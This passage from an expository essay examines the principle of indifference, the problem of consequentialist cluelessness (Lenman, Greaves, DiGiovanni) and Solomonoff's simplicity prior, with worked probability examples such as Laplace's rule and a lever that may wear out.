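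Greaves finds White's case persuasive but compares it to moving a bump in a carpet. The agent no longer has to find the right partition, but she now has to find out which symmetries are genuine, which is just as hard. At the cube factory, her evidence can be symmetric over equal intervals of length, of area or of volume, but not over more than one of these. If it isn't symmetric over any of them, the principle doesn't contradict itself, but it gives her no probabilities. Wilcox also avoids contradiction by limiting the principle, which in his version applies only where a finite set of outcomes has a uniquely correct partition.

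The physicist E. T. Jaynes hoped to find the right prior by asking which changes to a problem make no difference to it. Van Fraassen illustrates this approach with Buffon's needle problem. Someone drops a needle on a floor marked with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If the needle's angle and its distance from the nearest line are independent and uniformly distributed, the needle crosses a line with probability 1/π, or about 0.32. Experiments closely match this value. But one could equally assign a uniform distribution to how far the needle reaches towards the line, instead of to its angle, and the probability would then be 1/4.

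The direction of the lines on the floor shouldn't matter. If we rotate the floor, a uniform distribution over angles stays uniform, but a uniform distribution over reach does not. This counts in favour of 1/π.

For the cubes, the unit of measurement shouldn't matter. An agent who would assign the same probabilities in inches as in centimetres must treat equal ratios alike, so that an edge between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4. The probability of an interval from *a* to *b* is then proportional to log *b* − log *a*. Suppose the edges lie between 1 cm and 3 cm. The probability that an edge is at most 2 cm is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The faces of these cubes have areas between 1 cm² and 9 cm², and the probability that a face is at most 4 cm² is log 4 / log 9, which is the same number. Van Fraassen calls this a real success.

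It doesn't answer the original question, though, because the factory's cubes could be arbitrarily small and the logarithm has no lower limit. We can set a minimum edge length ourselves, but then the probabilities depend on it. The probability that an edge is at most 1 cm is about 0.77 with a minimum of 0.1 cm, and about 0.87 with a minimum of 0.01 cm.

The method breaks down on a puzzle about wine and water. A glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. What is the probability that at least half is water? Van Fraassen credits Peter Milne with showing that the answer depends on which quantity we apply the logarithmic rule to. If we apply it to the proportion of water in the glass, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9, we get about 0.27. If we apply it to the ratio of wine to water, which lies between 1/9 and 9, we get 1/2. Jaynes accepted that the problem remained ambiguous.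 His more general advice was to say exactly which changes leave a problem the same, because "complete ignorance" is too vague to determine a prior. This is good advice for someone who knows a lot about the situation, as we do with needles and floors, but an agent who needs a prior often doesn't know that much.

### What explains what

Huemer's rule for choosing a partition is to spread probability equally over the possibilities at the most explanatorily basic level. Causes are more basic than their effects, earlier events than later ones, and the parts of a thing than the whole. Suppose someone draws a marble that is red, blue or green, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Because the marble's color determines whether the lamp is on, each color gets a probability of 1/3, and so the lamp has a 1/3 probability of being on. This is a better answer than the 1/2 we would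 get by treating on and off as equally likely.

Huemer applies this to a driver who covers 100 miles in between one and two hours. If we are indifferent over durations, the probability that she took at most an hour and a half is 1/2. But her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour, and she took at most an hour and a half if it was above 66.7. If we are indifferent over speeds, the probability is therefore 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because the speed explains how long the journey took. But a driver who has to arrive at a particular time might choose her speed to fit, and then the duration would explain the speed. We would have to know something about her plans to apply the rule.

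The rule matters particularly for consequences, because one event can lead to many later ones. Climenhaga (2019), in *The structure of epistemic probabilities*, describes an urn with one black ball and one white ball. The probability of drawing black first is 1/2. You then learn that there will be a second draw. If the first ball is black, the second must be white. If the first is white, the experimenter will set it aside and add a green ball, so the second could be black or green. Giving each of the three possible histories a probability of 1/3 reduces the probability that the first ball is black from 1/2 to 1/3. This is absurd, because the first draw has not changed. Climenhaga instead divides the probability equally at the first draw and then again at the second, so black then white gets 1/2 and the other two histories get 1/4 each.

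An agent who counted whole futures would constantly make this mistake, thinking an event more likely just because more things could happen after it.

This might help the doctor. If a patient's body either tolerates the drug or doesn't, and other factors determine how severe a bad reaction is, she should assign a probability of 1/2 to the benefit and 1/4 to each degree of harm. On the table's figures, she should then use the drug. But if the effect depends on how much of the drug the body absorbs, with low absorption bringing a benefit, medium a slight harm and high a great harm, then the three levels of absorption are basic. Each gets 1/3, and she should withhold the drug. The right partition depends on a medical fact she doesn't know.

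Climenhaga proposes that agents who don't know the order of explanation give each possible order some probability and average the results. In a version of the urn example where you don't know which draw came first, the three histories get 5/12, 7/24 and 7/24. This works when there are two candidate orders and no reason to favor either. For a new drug, the doctor would need a list of possible mechanisms and a way to weight them, so the problem of partitions could return for the mechanisms. Huemer raises a related difficulty. When chemists learn that atoms have parts, they discover a level more basic than the one they applied the principle to, and they may have to revise their probabilities in some way other than by Bayes' rule.

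Even so, explanatory priority is the most promising of these replies. It explains why people trust some applications of the principle and not others, and an agent can use it to decide what to find out. It is least useful to an agent who knows nothing about the mechanisms and cannot investigate them.

### Infinitely many hypotheses

Suppose an agent thinks a lever may wear out. For each whole number *n*, one hypothesis is that the lever works for the first *n* presses and does harm on every press after that. These hypotheses can't all have the same probability. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probabilities of the first 1,000,001 add up to more than 1. Any other positive probability, however small, also gives a total above 1 once enough hypotheses are included. If each has a probability of 0, the total is 0, although one of them may have to be true.

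An agent could avoid this by giving up countable additivity, the requirement that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive cases add up to the probability that one of them is true. She could then give each hypothesis probability 0 and still be certain that one of them is true. But Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by other numbers, so a hypothesis that starts at 0 stays at 0 after any observation that had positive probability, and she would never learn when the lever wears out.

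If she keeps countable additivity, her probabilities must eventually shrink towards 0 as she goes down the list. She could give the hypotheses 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, or put most of the weight on wear after about a thousand presses. On any such prior, some finite set of hypotheses has more than 99% of the probability. The principle of indifference does not determine which set, which is one reason to rank the hypotheses another way, such as by simplicity. Wilcox and Williamson both restrict their arguments to finite cases, although Williamson says the principle also extends consistently to some infinite languages.

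A continuous quantity, such as the edge length of a cube, can have a uniform distribution if it has an upper and a lower limit. The agent gives equal probability to equal intervals rather than to single points, but has to choose the scale on which the intervals are equal.

### The lever and Laplace's rule

Three presses of the lever have all worked, and the agent is considering a fourth. If she gives equal probability to each of the 16 possible sequences of four results, the earlier successes don't affect her probability that the fourth press will work, as in the no-free-lunch example. That probability is 1/2, so the expected value of pressing is 4 × 1/2 − 3 = −1, and she should not press it.

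The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates this result with 1,000 ravens, each either black or white. You have seen 100, all black. If you give equal probability to every distribution of colours that fits what you have seen, the probability that all the ravens are black is 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰, a number with 271 digits. Huemer lists Peirce, Wittgenstein and Keynes among the philosophers who have nevertheless accepted this way of assigning probabilities.

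An agent can also be indifferent over the number of successes. Four presses could produce 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 successes, so she gives each number a probability of 1/5, then divides that probability equally among the orders in which those successes could occur.

| Successes in four presses | Possible orders | Probability of each order if all sequences are equally likely | Probability of each order if all numbers of successes are equally likely |
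|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

After three successes, only two sequences are still possible. Four successes in a row had a prior of 1/5, and three successes followed by a harm had 1/20. Her probability that the fourth press will work is therefore

(1/5) / (1/5 + 1/20) = 4/5.

Pressing now has an expected value of 4 × 4/5 − 3 = 0.2, so she should press. Both agents have followed the principle of indifference with the same values and evidence, but they make opposite decisions.

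The figure of 4/5 is an instance of Laplace's rule of succession. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial will succeed is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If every press succeeds, an agent who uses this rule is undecided about the lever after two presses, when her probability is 3/4, and favours pressing from the third success on. Someone who has seen 100 black ravens and no others has a probability of 101/102 that the next is black. Her probability that all 1,000 are black is only about 0.10, but this is far more than 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰.

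Rudolf Carnap, who tried in the mid-twentieth century to derive probabilities from logic, called the two kinds of possibility state descriptions and structure descriptions. A state description specifies every individual case, such as "the first three presses work and the fourth does harm". A structure description specifies only how many cases there are of each kind, such as "three work and one does harm". Four presses of the lever have sixteen state descriptions and five structure descriptions. Carnap favoured giving each structure description equal weight and then dividing that weight equally among the matching state descriptions, which leads to Laplace's rule. Carnap later withdrew his support for this approach, which Huemer regrets.

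Starting with structures permits learning from experience, which is a reason to want it to be right, but an agent who was unsure whether to learn from experience could not use that as her premise. Huemer justifies it by appealing to explanatory priority. He supposes that the lever has some objective chance *c* of working on each press, and that this chance explains the results. The agent should therefore be indifferent over the values of *c* between 0 and 1. The probability of three successes in a row is then the average of *c*³ over that range, which is 1/4, and the probability of four is the average of *c*⁴, which is 1/5. The probability of a fourth success after three is 1/5 divided by 1/4, which is 4/5 again.

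This argument depends on a view about the nature of chance. On the view associated with Hume, laws and chances only summarise what happens, so particular events are more basic than chances. Huemer accepts that a Humean who applies his rule should be indifferent over sequences, and so should leave the lever alone. He takes this as a reason to reject the Humean view. An opponent could reply that Huemer has chosen a theory of chance because it supports induction, when the theory was meant to show that induction is justified.

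Gallow (2022), in *Indifference to anti-Humean chances*, argues that anti-Humeans cannot satisfy both a principle of indifference and the rule that one's credences should follow the chances. One response Gallow considers is to be indifferent only over accounts of what happens, leaving out the chances. In the lever example, those accounts are the sixteen sequences, so this response again gives a probability of 1/2.

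Suppose Huemer is right that the agent should apply indifference to chances first. She must still decide how to measure them, as she had to with the cubes. If she is indifferent over the chance that a single press works, her probability of a fourth success after three is 4/5. It is only 2/3, and she should not press, if she is instead indifferent over the chance that two presses in a row both do harm, which is (1 − *c*)². Huemer could fairly answer that the chance for one press explains the chance for two. But something about the lever, perhaps the wear on a spring, explains the chance for one press. If his rule applies at the most basic level, the agent should be indifferent over the amount of wear, and to get a probability from that she has to know how wear affects the chance of harm.

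## Does indifference let an agent ignore effects it cannot foresee?

In the lever example, two ways of applying the principle of indifference led to opposite choices, and the agent could decide between them only by learning how the lever works. The principle seems to require no such knowledge when it is applied to effects the agent cannot foresee. Most effects of any action are of this kind, and she might hope to leave them all out of her calculations because they are as likely to be good as bad.

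James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that an agent can't ignore effects it cannot foresee. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, gives the example of a doctor who saved a pregnant woman's life many centuries ago. This seems clearly good, but the woman turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Lenman thinks everyone is in the doctor's position. Even helping an old lady across the road delays a few strangers, which changes who is later born and so affects all of later history. The visible effect is tiny by comparison. If the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, nobody has any idea which acts are right, and Lenman concludes that consequentialism can't guide anyone.

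Greaves thinks the problem extends beyond consequentialism. Any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so its followers also need to know whether unforeseen effects would reverse their judgements. Someone who cares only about her own family faces the same problem, because her descendants also depend on unforeseen effects.

### Fading and cancelling out

Greaves finds it implausible that an act's remote effects are too small to matter. G. E. Moore had suggested in 1903 that an act's effects probably diminish over time until they hardly differ from those of its alternatives, and J. J. C. Smart later compared them to the last ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that a child who would not otherwise have existed will do many things that matter more than helping one old lady across the road, and that the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation.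 Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, agrees that the effects grow. He regards each conception as a kind of lottery in which a slight change of timing can change the winner.

A handout on Lenman's argument from MIT OpenCourseWare considers a narrower sense of "consequence". In ordinary speech, we often say that a chain of causes ends where a coincidence or someone else's free choice intervenes. In this sense, few of the distant effects would be consequences of stopping. But the handout warns that this sense may stray too far from the spirit of consequentialism. Someone who gives to famine relief relies on the free choices of aid workers, and it would be odd if the meals they served didn't count in favour of giving.

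Another suggestion, that good and bad effects cancel out, is only partly right. Suppose stopping instead of walking on makes *n* unforeseen differences to the world, each independently worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their sum is a random walk, with an average of 0 but an expected distance from 0 of about √(2*n*/π). This distance is about 80 for 10,000 effects and about 800 for a million. Most of the 10,000 effects cancel, since 80 is less than 1% of 10,000, but the expected remainder is still 80 times the size of any single effect, and it grows with *n*.

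Suppose the foreseen benefit of stopping is also worth 1. With 10,000 unforeseen effects, the probability that stopping turns out better than walking on is only about 50.4%. Greaves accepts that, in general, nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually have better consequences than another, and Lenman is right to that extent.

### Cancelling in expectation

Greaves's answer is that an agent should compare expected values, and that unforeseeable effects make no difference to the comparison. Let A₁ be stopping and A₂ walking on. Let E₁ be a future that contains a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, and E₂ a future without him. The agent considers two hypotheses about consequences:

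- A₁ would lead to E₁, and A₂ would lead to E₂.
- A₁ would lead to E₂, and A₂ would lead to E₁.

Let *p* be her probability for the hypothesis that stopping brings the dictator about, and *q* her probability for the hypothesis that stopping prevents him. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the values of the two futures. Together, the hypotheses add this much to the expected value of stopping compared with that of walking on:

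*p*(*v*₁ − *v*₂) + *q*(*v*₂ − *v*₁) = (*p* − *q*)(*v*₁ − *v*₂).

If *p* equals *q*, this is zero, however terrible the dictator would be. Greaves argues that the agent has no reason to expect one pairing of acts and effects more than the other, so *p* should equal *q*. The same reasoning applies to every other unforeseeable effect. That leaves only the foreseeable effects, which make stopping better by 1, even though it has barely more than an even chance of turning out better.

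Fred Feldman claims that expected values only make things worse, because the agent would have to work out the expected value of each act, including everything that might happen over the rest of history. Greaves replies that the agent needs only the difference between the acts' expected values. Anything equally likely to happen whichever act the agent chooses doesn't affect that difference.

The two probabilities must be exactly equal, though. Suppose the help is worth 1 and the dictator −1 billion. If the agent thinks the probability that stopping causes the dictator exceeds the probability that it prevents him by just one in a hundred million, the expected value of stopping falls by 10, and she should walk on. Greaves therefore defines foreseeable effects broadly, as those the agent has clear overall reason to regard as more likely on one option than another, even if they are extremely unlikely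 on both.

Greaves uses the principle of indifference to move from having no more reason to expect one pairing than the other to giving them equal probabilities. The unrestricted principle gives contradictory probabilities when there are several ways to divide the possibilities, and Greaves concedes that she can't yet say exactly which restricted version is true. But she thinks the principle clearly works in this case, because every story in which stopping leads to the dictator has an equally plausible counterpart in which walking on does.

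This is a good reason to treat the case differently from the coloured books. "Red" and "not red" looked symmetric until we divided "not red" into blue, green and the rest. The two hypotheses about the dictator are the same except that the acts are swapped. If we divide one hypothesis by the country he rules, the other divides in the same way, so adding detail never makes one side look larger.

Hájek would object to how these hypotheses are stated. He denies that there is a fact about which child would have been conceived if someone had gone to the pub instead of helping the old lady. That person could have walked through the pub door a millisecond earlier or later, with very different results for later generations, and nobody controls their movements that precisely. He recommends using the probabilities of outcomes given each act instead. Greaves's argument still works with these probabilities,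 because the agent also has no reason to think that the dictator is more probable given one act than given the other.

### Lenman, Chappell and Jay

Lenman anticipated an appeal to expected value and rejected it because he thought the principle of indifference was false. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, agrees with him that nobody can predict the long-term consequences of actions, and concedes that we can't defend the principle independently. But she argues that practical rationality can't do without it, so anyone who abandons it loses far more than consequentialism. Her argument makes it hard to use Lenman's objection against consequentialists alone, but it doesn't show that the principle is true, since people may be unable to do without a false assumption.

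Lenman proposes that people should concern themselves with the visible consequences of what they do. In the case of the old lady, following this advice means acting exactly as Greaves recommends. Lenman and Greaves disagree about whether someone who cares about all the consequences is justified in acting that way.

Lenman also complained that an expected value of zero means something different when it comes from total ignorance than when we know that nothing important will follow. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell accepts the difference but thinks it should affect our feelings, not our choices. He imagines a box which, if opened, will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. Someone who can't find out which has no more reason to open it than to leave it shut. But she should care enormously about the answer and badly want more information, whereas she would have no reason to if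 she knew the box was empty.

Chappell doubts that the agent needs a principle of indifference. The agent begins with an estimate, such as one life saved. A critic suggests that the child she saves may have a genocidal descendant. Chappell thinks this gives the agent no reason to revise her estimate unless the critic can show that saving the child increases the risk of genocide. On this view, she can keep her estimate without dividing up the possibilities or assigning them equal probabilities.

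This is a convincing reply to the critic, and it explains why people rightly ignore such speculation. But if the agent's estimate is her expected value for everything that will follow, it implies that the possible genocides contribute nothing on balance, which is what the principle of indifference says. If it covers only the effects she can see, she still needs a reason to treat it as an estimate of the whole. Chappell's conclusion is also weaker than Greaves's, since he argues only that the agent may keep her estimate, whereas Greaves holds that any other estimate would be irrational.

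Christopher Jay raised a different objection in *Utilitas* in 2020. He set aside the usual doubts about whether the principle is rational and argued that consequentialists who use it get unacceptable results about what people ought to do. Suppose a farmer is deciding whether to drain a field, and draining it has a known benefit of 2. She has one free day, which is only enough time to study the effect on either the village well, where she would discover a harm of 5, or the fishery, where she would discover a benefit of 5. Indifference sets whichever effect she doesn't study to zero. If she studies the well, draining has an expected value of 2 − 5 = −3, so she ought not to drain the field. If she studies the fishery, it has an expected value of 2 + 5 = 7, so she ought to. Her obligation seems to depend on which effect she happened to study.

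A consequentialist might say instead that an effect is foreseeable if the farmer could have found out about it. But she could have found out about either effect but not both, so it would be indeterminate which one counts and therefore what she ought to do. Jay concludes that anyone who ignores unforeseeable effects on grounds of indifference must accept either arbitrary variation in people's obligations or indeterminacy.

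Forschler (2022), in *Reply to Jay on Subjective Consequentialism and Deontic Variance*, considers the variation harmless because it may result from the best strategy available to someone with limited time and knowledge. This seems right. The farmer can ask in advance which inquiry is more likely to improve her decision, and she should study the well if it looks more important. If the two look equally important, what she learns is partly a matter of luck, as is true of evidence generally. For example, a doctor's choice of treatment can properly depend on which of two equally promising tests she ordered. Jay's objection therefore applies to any theory on which a person's obligations depend on her evidence, whether or not it includes a principle of indifference.

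### Reasons on both sides

In the case of the old lady, the agent has no reason to connect either act with the dictator. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. She contrasts it with complex cluelessness, which arises between two acts under three conditions:

1. The agent has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of A₁ would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of A₂.
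2. She has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of A₂ would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of A₁.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

"Unforeseeable" has to include effects that she has specific reasons to expect, as long as those reasons don't give her a clear overall answer.

Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. When she wrote, charity evaluators ranked it near the top, and their standard calculation counted only the deaths it prevented among children under five. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years and may have children. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other families choose to have, in ways that are hard to estimate. If the nets increase the population on balance, there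 are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad, and either the good or the harm might outweigh the benefit to the child.

Exchanging the acts, which worked for the dictator, doesn't work here. "Giving the nets would increase the population" is more plausible than "withholding the nets would increase the population", because preventing children's deaths obviously increases the population. Exchanging the acts also doesn't help us decide whether a larger population would be better or worse. The arguments that the world has too many people concern different things from the arguments that it has too few, so the two sets aren't symmetrical.

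The donor might still be tempted to give each answer a probability of 1/2. Suppose the direct benefit of the nets is worth 1, and the effects of a larger population are worth either +5 or −5. If *r* is her probability that they are good, the expected value of giving is

1 + 5*r* − 5(1 − *r*) = 10*r* − 4.

The expected value is positive only if *r* is greater than 0.4. When *r* is 1/2, it is 1, the same as if she had ignored population. When *r* is 0.35, it is −0.5, so giving does more harm than good in expectation. She would need a reason for choosing 1/2 to reach the evaluators' conclusion through indifference. But Greaves says that no remotely plausible principle requires equal confidence in a claim and its negation whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

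Besides effects on population, Greaves cites Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may provide less care themselves and citizens may demand less of them. Greaves finds the same pattern outside charity, in decisions about whether to go to war, take a job, have children or give up caffeine. Most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. She takes this as a sign either that would-be donors worry too much or that her three conditions don't fully explain what troubles them.

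*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. It is hard to find a purely simple case. Helping the old lady, for example, delays the traffic, but it may also encourage onlookers to help strangers, or leave them thinking that somebody else will always do it.

The distinction seems easier to defend if we apply it to the ways an act produces effects instead of to whole acts. A delay of twenty seconds will change who is conceived, but the agent has no reason to think it will favour better people or worse ones. She can therefore treat the acts as interchangeable when she considers effects of timing, and those effects cancel in her calculation. She can't do the same for the example she sets, because seeing someone help affects onlookers differently from seeing someone walk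 past. How much she can ignore depends on how much of the future her act affects through timing alone.

### Effects nobody has thought of

The agent in Greaves's argument can at least describe the dictator she might cause. In a 2025 series of essays, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that people trying to do the most good for everyone, now and in the future, face a harder problem, which he calls unawareness. They have never thought of some of the outcomes that matter, and they think of others too broadly to evaluate them. For example, "humanity settles other planets" covers both wonderful and dreadful futures.

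DiGiovanni (2026), in a forum post also titled *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises. First, to prefer one act to another on grounds of impartial altruism, a person must in some sense expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would assign it a higher expected value. Second, if she understands the consequences too coarsely, she has no basis for expecting this idealised self to rank one act above the other, or to rank them equal. Third, people do understand the consequences this coarsely. It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on these grounds, although people may have other reasons for choosing, such as honesty or compassion.

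The obvious reply is that unknown effects cancel in expectation. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who takes this view of how our acts affect who is born over thousands of years. DiGiovanni also quotes the researcher Nate Soares, who says that if he has no idea what future surprises will look like, and no reason to think they make an event more or less likely, he can leave his probability for the event unchanged and expect it to move around more later.

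DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall doesn't show that they balance exactly. One reason he gives is that discovering a new possible consequence should change our beliefs about those we haven't discovered, which breaks the symmetry.

By itself, this doesn't refute the cancellation argument. Suppose an agent's estimate for everything she hasn't thought of is 0, and she expects her next discovery to move it to +2 or −2 with equal probability. The average of those two possible estimates is 0, so 0 is a consistent starting estimate even though she knows it will change. Similarly, someone can give heads a probability of 1/2 before a toss while knowing that this will change once the coin lands.

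The argument is much stronger when applied to discoveries people have already made. DiGiovanni points out that altruists have repeatedly come across considerations that reversed their view of whether a project was good or bad. He adds that the possibilities people think of are a biased sample, since people may be more likely to notice the ones they find interesting. An agent who knows this has some evidence about the effects she hasn't considered. If she is deciding whether to support a new pesticide, she may recall that earlier chemicals did unexpected harm, which suggests that the effects she hasn't considered are worse than she would otherwise assume. She may also suspect that people notice the dangers of new things more readily than the dangers of going without them, which suggests that those effects are better. These two considerations are not symmetric, and they may not have equal weight.

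Robi Rahman, a reader of the 2026 post, thought that if the agent has information about the direction in which her estimates are biased, she should correct them and act on the corrected figures. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions and that the overall correction is ambiguous, which he considers fundamentally different from having no correction to make.

Whether Rahman's advice works depends on how precisely the agent can weigh the evidence. Suppose the foreseen benefit of the pesticide is 1. If the history of chemicals should lower her estimate by 3 and the bias against novelty should raise it by 2.5, the total is 0.5, and she should support it. She should use any known asymmetry in this way, and Greaves would agree, since such effects are foreseeable under her definition. But suppose the agent can say only that the reduction should be between 1 and 4, and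 the increase between 1 and 3. The total could then be anything from −2 to 3. Rahman advises her to correct her estimate but doesn't say by how much. She could take the midpoint of each range, but then she would be assuming the kind of balance that was in dispute.

DiGiovanni attributes to Greaves and MacAskill the view that this is just ordinary uncertainty, and that people can make trade-offs between possibilities even when they lack information about them. He replies that an agent facing ordinary uncertainty can specify exactly which outcomes she is trading off, but here she can't. The difference may be only one of degree, since hardly anybody specifies the outcomes of a career or a marriage exactly either. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a competition for critiques of the argument, similarly says it is unclear where the line falls between understanding a decision well enough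 to trust one's best guess and understanding it too poorly to have one.

DiGiovanni asks whether the comparison between two acts changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. He thinks it usually doesn't in small, familiar problems, but does in impartial altruism. When another reader asked in July 2026 whether people are always clueless, DiGiovanni answered that, from an impartial point of view, they probably are at present about any two acts, although much more evidence and better models of the universe might change this.

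That seems too sweeping for acts that differ only in their timing. Someone choosing whether to tie her left shoe or her right shoe first has not thought of most of the possible effects, but any possible effect of starting with the left has a counterpart for starting with the right, so she can apply indifference without listing them. This symmetry is of little use for the pesticide, or for most decisions that people deliberate over, because they deliberate when the options differ in ways that might matter. Anyone who needs a single expected value for those decisions has to weight the unlisted possibilities by some rule other than indifference.

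## How does a simplicity prior work, and what supports it?

An agent who weights hypotheses by simplicity needs neither a symmetry between her options nor a complete list of what might happen. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives some weight to every hypothesis a computer could run, including those nobody has thought of. Hutter counts this as a major advantage. Astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and Bayesians have struggled to say what prior his theory should have had when the evidence came first. Under Solomonoff's rule, the theory always had a weight, which depends only on how briefly it can be stated. A theory built around known data has to include those data, which makes it longer and lowers its prior.

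### Three measures of simplicity

A hypothesis can be simple because it posits few kinds of entity, because it has few adjustable parameters, or because a short computer program can produce its predictions. These measures often agree. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people would continue with 10. The formula 2*k* produces these numbers, but so does 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, which gives 58 as the next number. The longer formula has five coefficients instead of one, and a program for it would also be longer.

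But the measures can give different results. A hypothesis may have only one parameter, but if its value has a million digits with no pattern, any program for the hypothesis must contain them all. A theory may posit fifty kinds of particle and still have a short program if one formula gives all their masses.

### Weighting programs by length

Solomonoff's prior, also called the universal prior, weights hypotheses by program length. A program is a string of 0s and 1s that runs on a reference machine, the computer or programming language that determines what each string does. The program outputs a sequence of observations, also coded as 0s and 1s, so each program is a hypothesis about what the agent will observe. A program of *n* bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

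If every string were a program, these weights would have an infinite total, because the weights of the two one-bit strings add up to 1, those of the four two-bit strings add up to 1 again, and so on. A prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another, prevents this. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, illustrate such a code with a box that holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. The code for a carrot is 0, for an apple 10 and for an orange 11. The weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1. Adding 00 would break the rule because it begins with 0, the code for a carrot.

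The weights in a prefix-free code never add up to more than 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. An endless series of fair coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, has probability 2⁻ⁿ of beginning with a given *n*-bit program. In a prefix-free code, no series can begin with two different programs, so these events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to at most 1.

The agent's probability for a sequence of observations *x* is M(*x*), the sum of the weights of all the programs whose output begins with *x*. After observing *x*, her probability that the next observation will be a 1 is M(*x*1) / M(*x*). As observations come in, she discards the programs whose output doesn't match them, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. The introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* defines M(*x*) as the probability that the machine's output starts with *x* if someone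 supplies its program by tossing a fair coin.

A hypothesis can also involve chance, as when a program computes the probability of heads instead of predicting each toss. Hutter gives such a hypothesis a prior of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string with no pattern has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

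### A limit on mistakes

The best-known argument for the universal prior is that an agent who uses it will make few mistakes if some short program generates what she observes. Suppose the program has 100 bits. It starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and never makes a wrong prediction, so the agent's probability for the whole sequence of observations never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This probability is the product of the probabilities she gave to each observation in turn. Each time she gives the actual next observation a probability of 1/2 or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence is.

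Hutter states the bound more exactly. The probabilities she gives to wrong predictions, summed over every step, total at most K × ln 2, or about 69 for a program of 100 bits. When the observations involve chance, a similar bound limits the total expected gap between her probabilities and the true ones.

He also argues that no other reasonable prior can do much better. Suppose a rival prior takes *c* bits to describe. The universal prior then gives every hypothesis at least about 2⁻ᶜ times the weight it has under the rival, so an agent who uses the universal prior makes at most about *c* more of these mistakes than one who uses the rival. Someone who uses Laplace's rule can never become confident that a lever will work on every future press, because her uniform prior gives probability 0 to the hypothesis that its chance of success is exactly 1. The universal prior gives this hypothesis a positive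 weight, so repeated successes can raise its probability. If an agent gives it half of her prior and spreads the rest evenly over the possible chances of success, its probability after *n* successes is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 4/5 after three.

These results support Occam's razor less than they seem to. An agent can give "it always works" half her prior for any reason, and the reasoning about mistakes applies to any weights. If she initially gives some bizarre, complicated hypothesis a weight of 1/2 and it is true, she will give the actual observation a probability of 1/2 or less at most once. The bound therefore shows that people quickly learn the kinds of patterns they expect, whether simple or complicated.

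Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, attributes the predictor's success to what he calls universal dominance. Every computable hypothesis has a positive weight, so the agent's probability for any sequence is at least that weight times the hypothesis's own probability for it. He doubts that Occam's razor adds anything to this explanation. Hutter could reply, correctly, that a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ allows far fewer mistakes than one of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But no prior can give every hypothesis a large weight, and to favour the simple ones we would need some reason to expect the truth to be among them.

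One attractive reading of the bound treats each hypothesis as a forecaster, and doesn't assume that a program generates the world. A forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Sterkenburg shows that if an agent combines forecasters, her loss on any sequence exceeds that of any one forecaster by at most −log *w*, where *w* is that forecaster's starting weight. For a weight of 1/8, this is three bits. If she could combine every computable forecaster, she would do nearly as well as the best of them, whatever the world was like. Sterkenburg compares this to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, that induction succeeds if any method does.

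But no computer program can carry out this plan, for a reason the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in a 1963 critique of Carnap. Given any forecaster that a computer can run, a program can build a sequence by computing the forecaster's probabilities at each step and choosing a next observation with a probability of 1/2 or less. This sequence is computable, but the forecaster never learns it. A forecaster that learns every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable, and an agent can only approximate it. Neth (2022) adds in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that different computable approximations do not always converge.

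Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate the ideal is almost empty, because for any method that a computer can run, we can choose a reference machine and a limit on computing time that make the method count as an approximation. He recommends thinking instead about which assumptions suit the problem.

### Programs that take actions

To extend the universal prior from passive observation to decisions, Legg and Hutter use programs that take an action as input, return an observation and a reward, and then wait for the next action. They call anything that responds to the agent this way an environment. Each such program is a hypothesis about consequences because it gives an observation and a reward for any action the agent might take.

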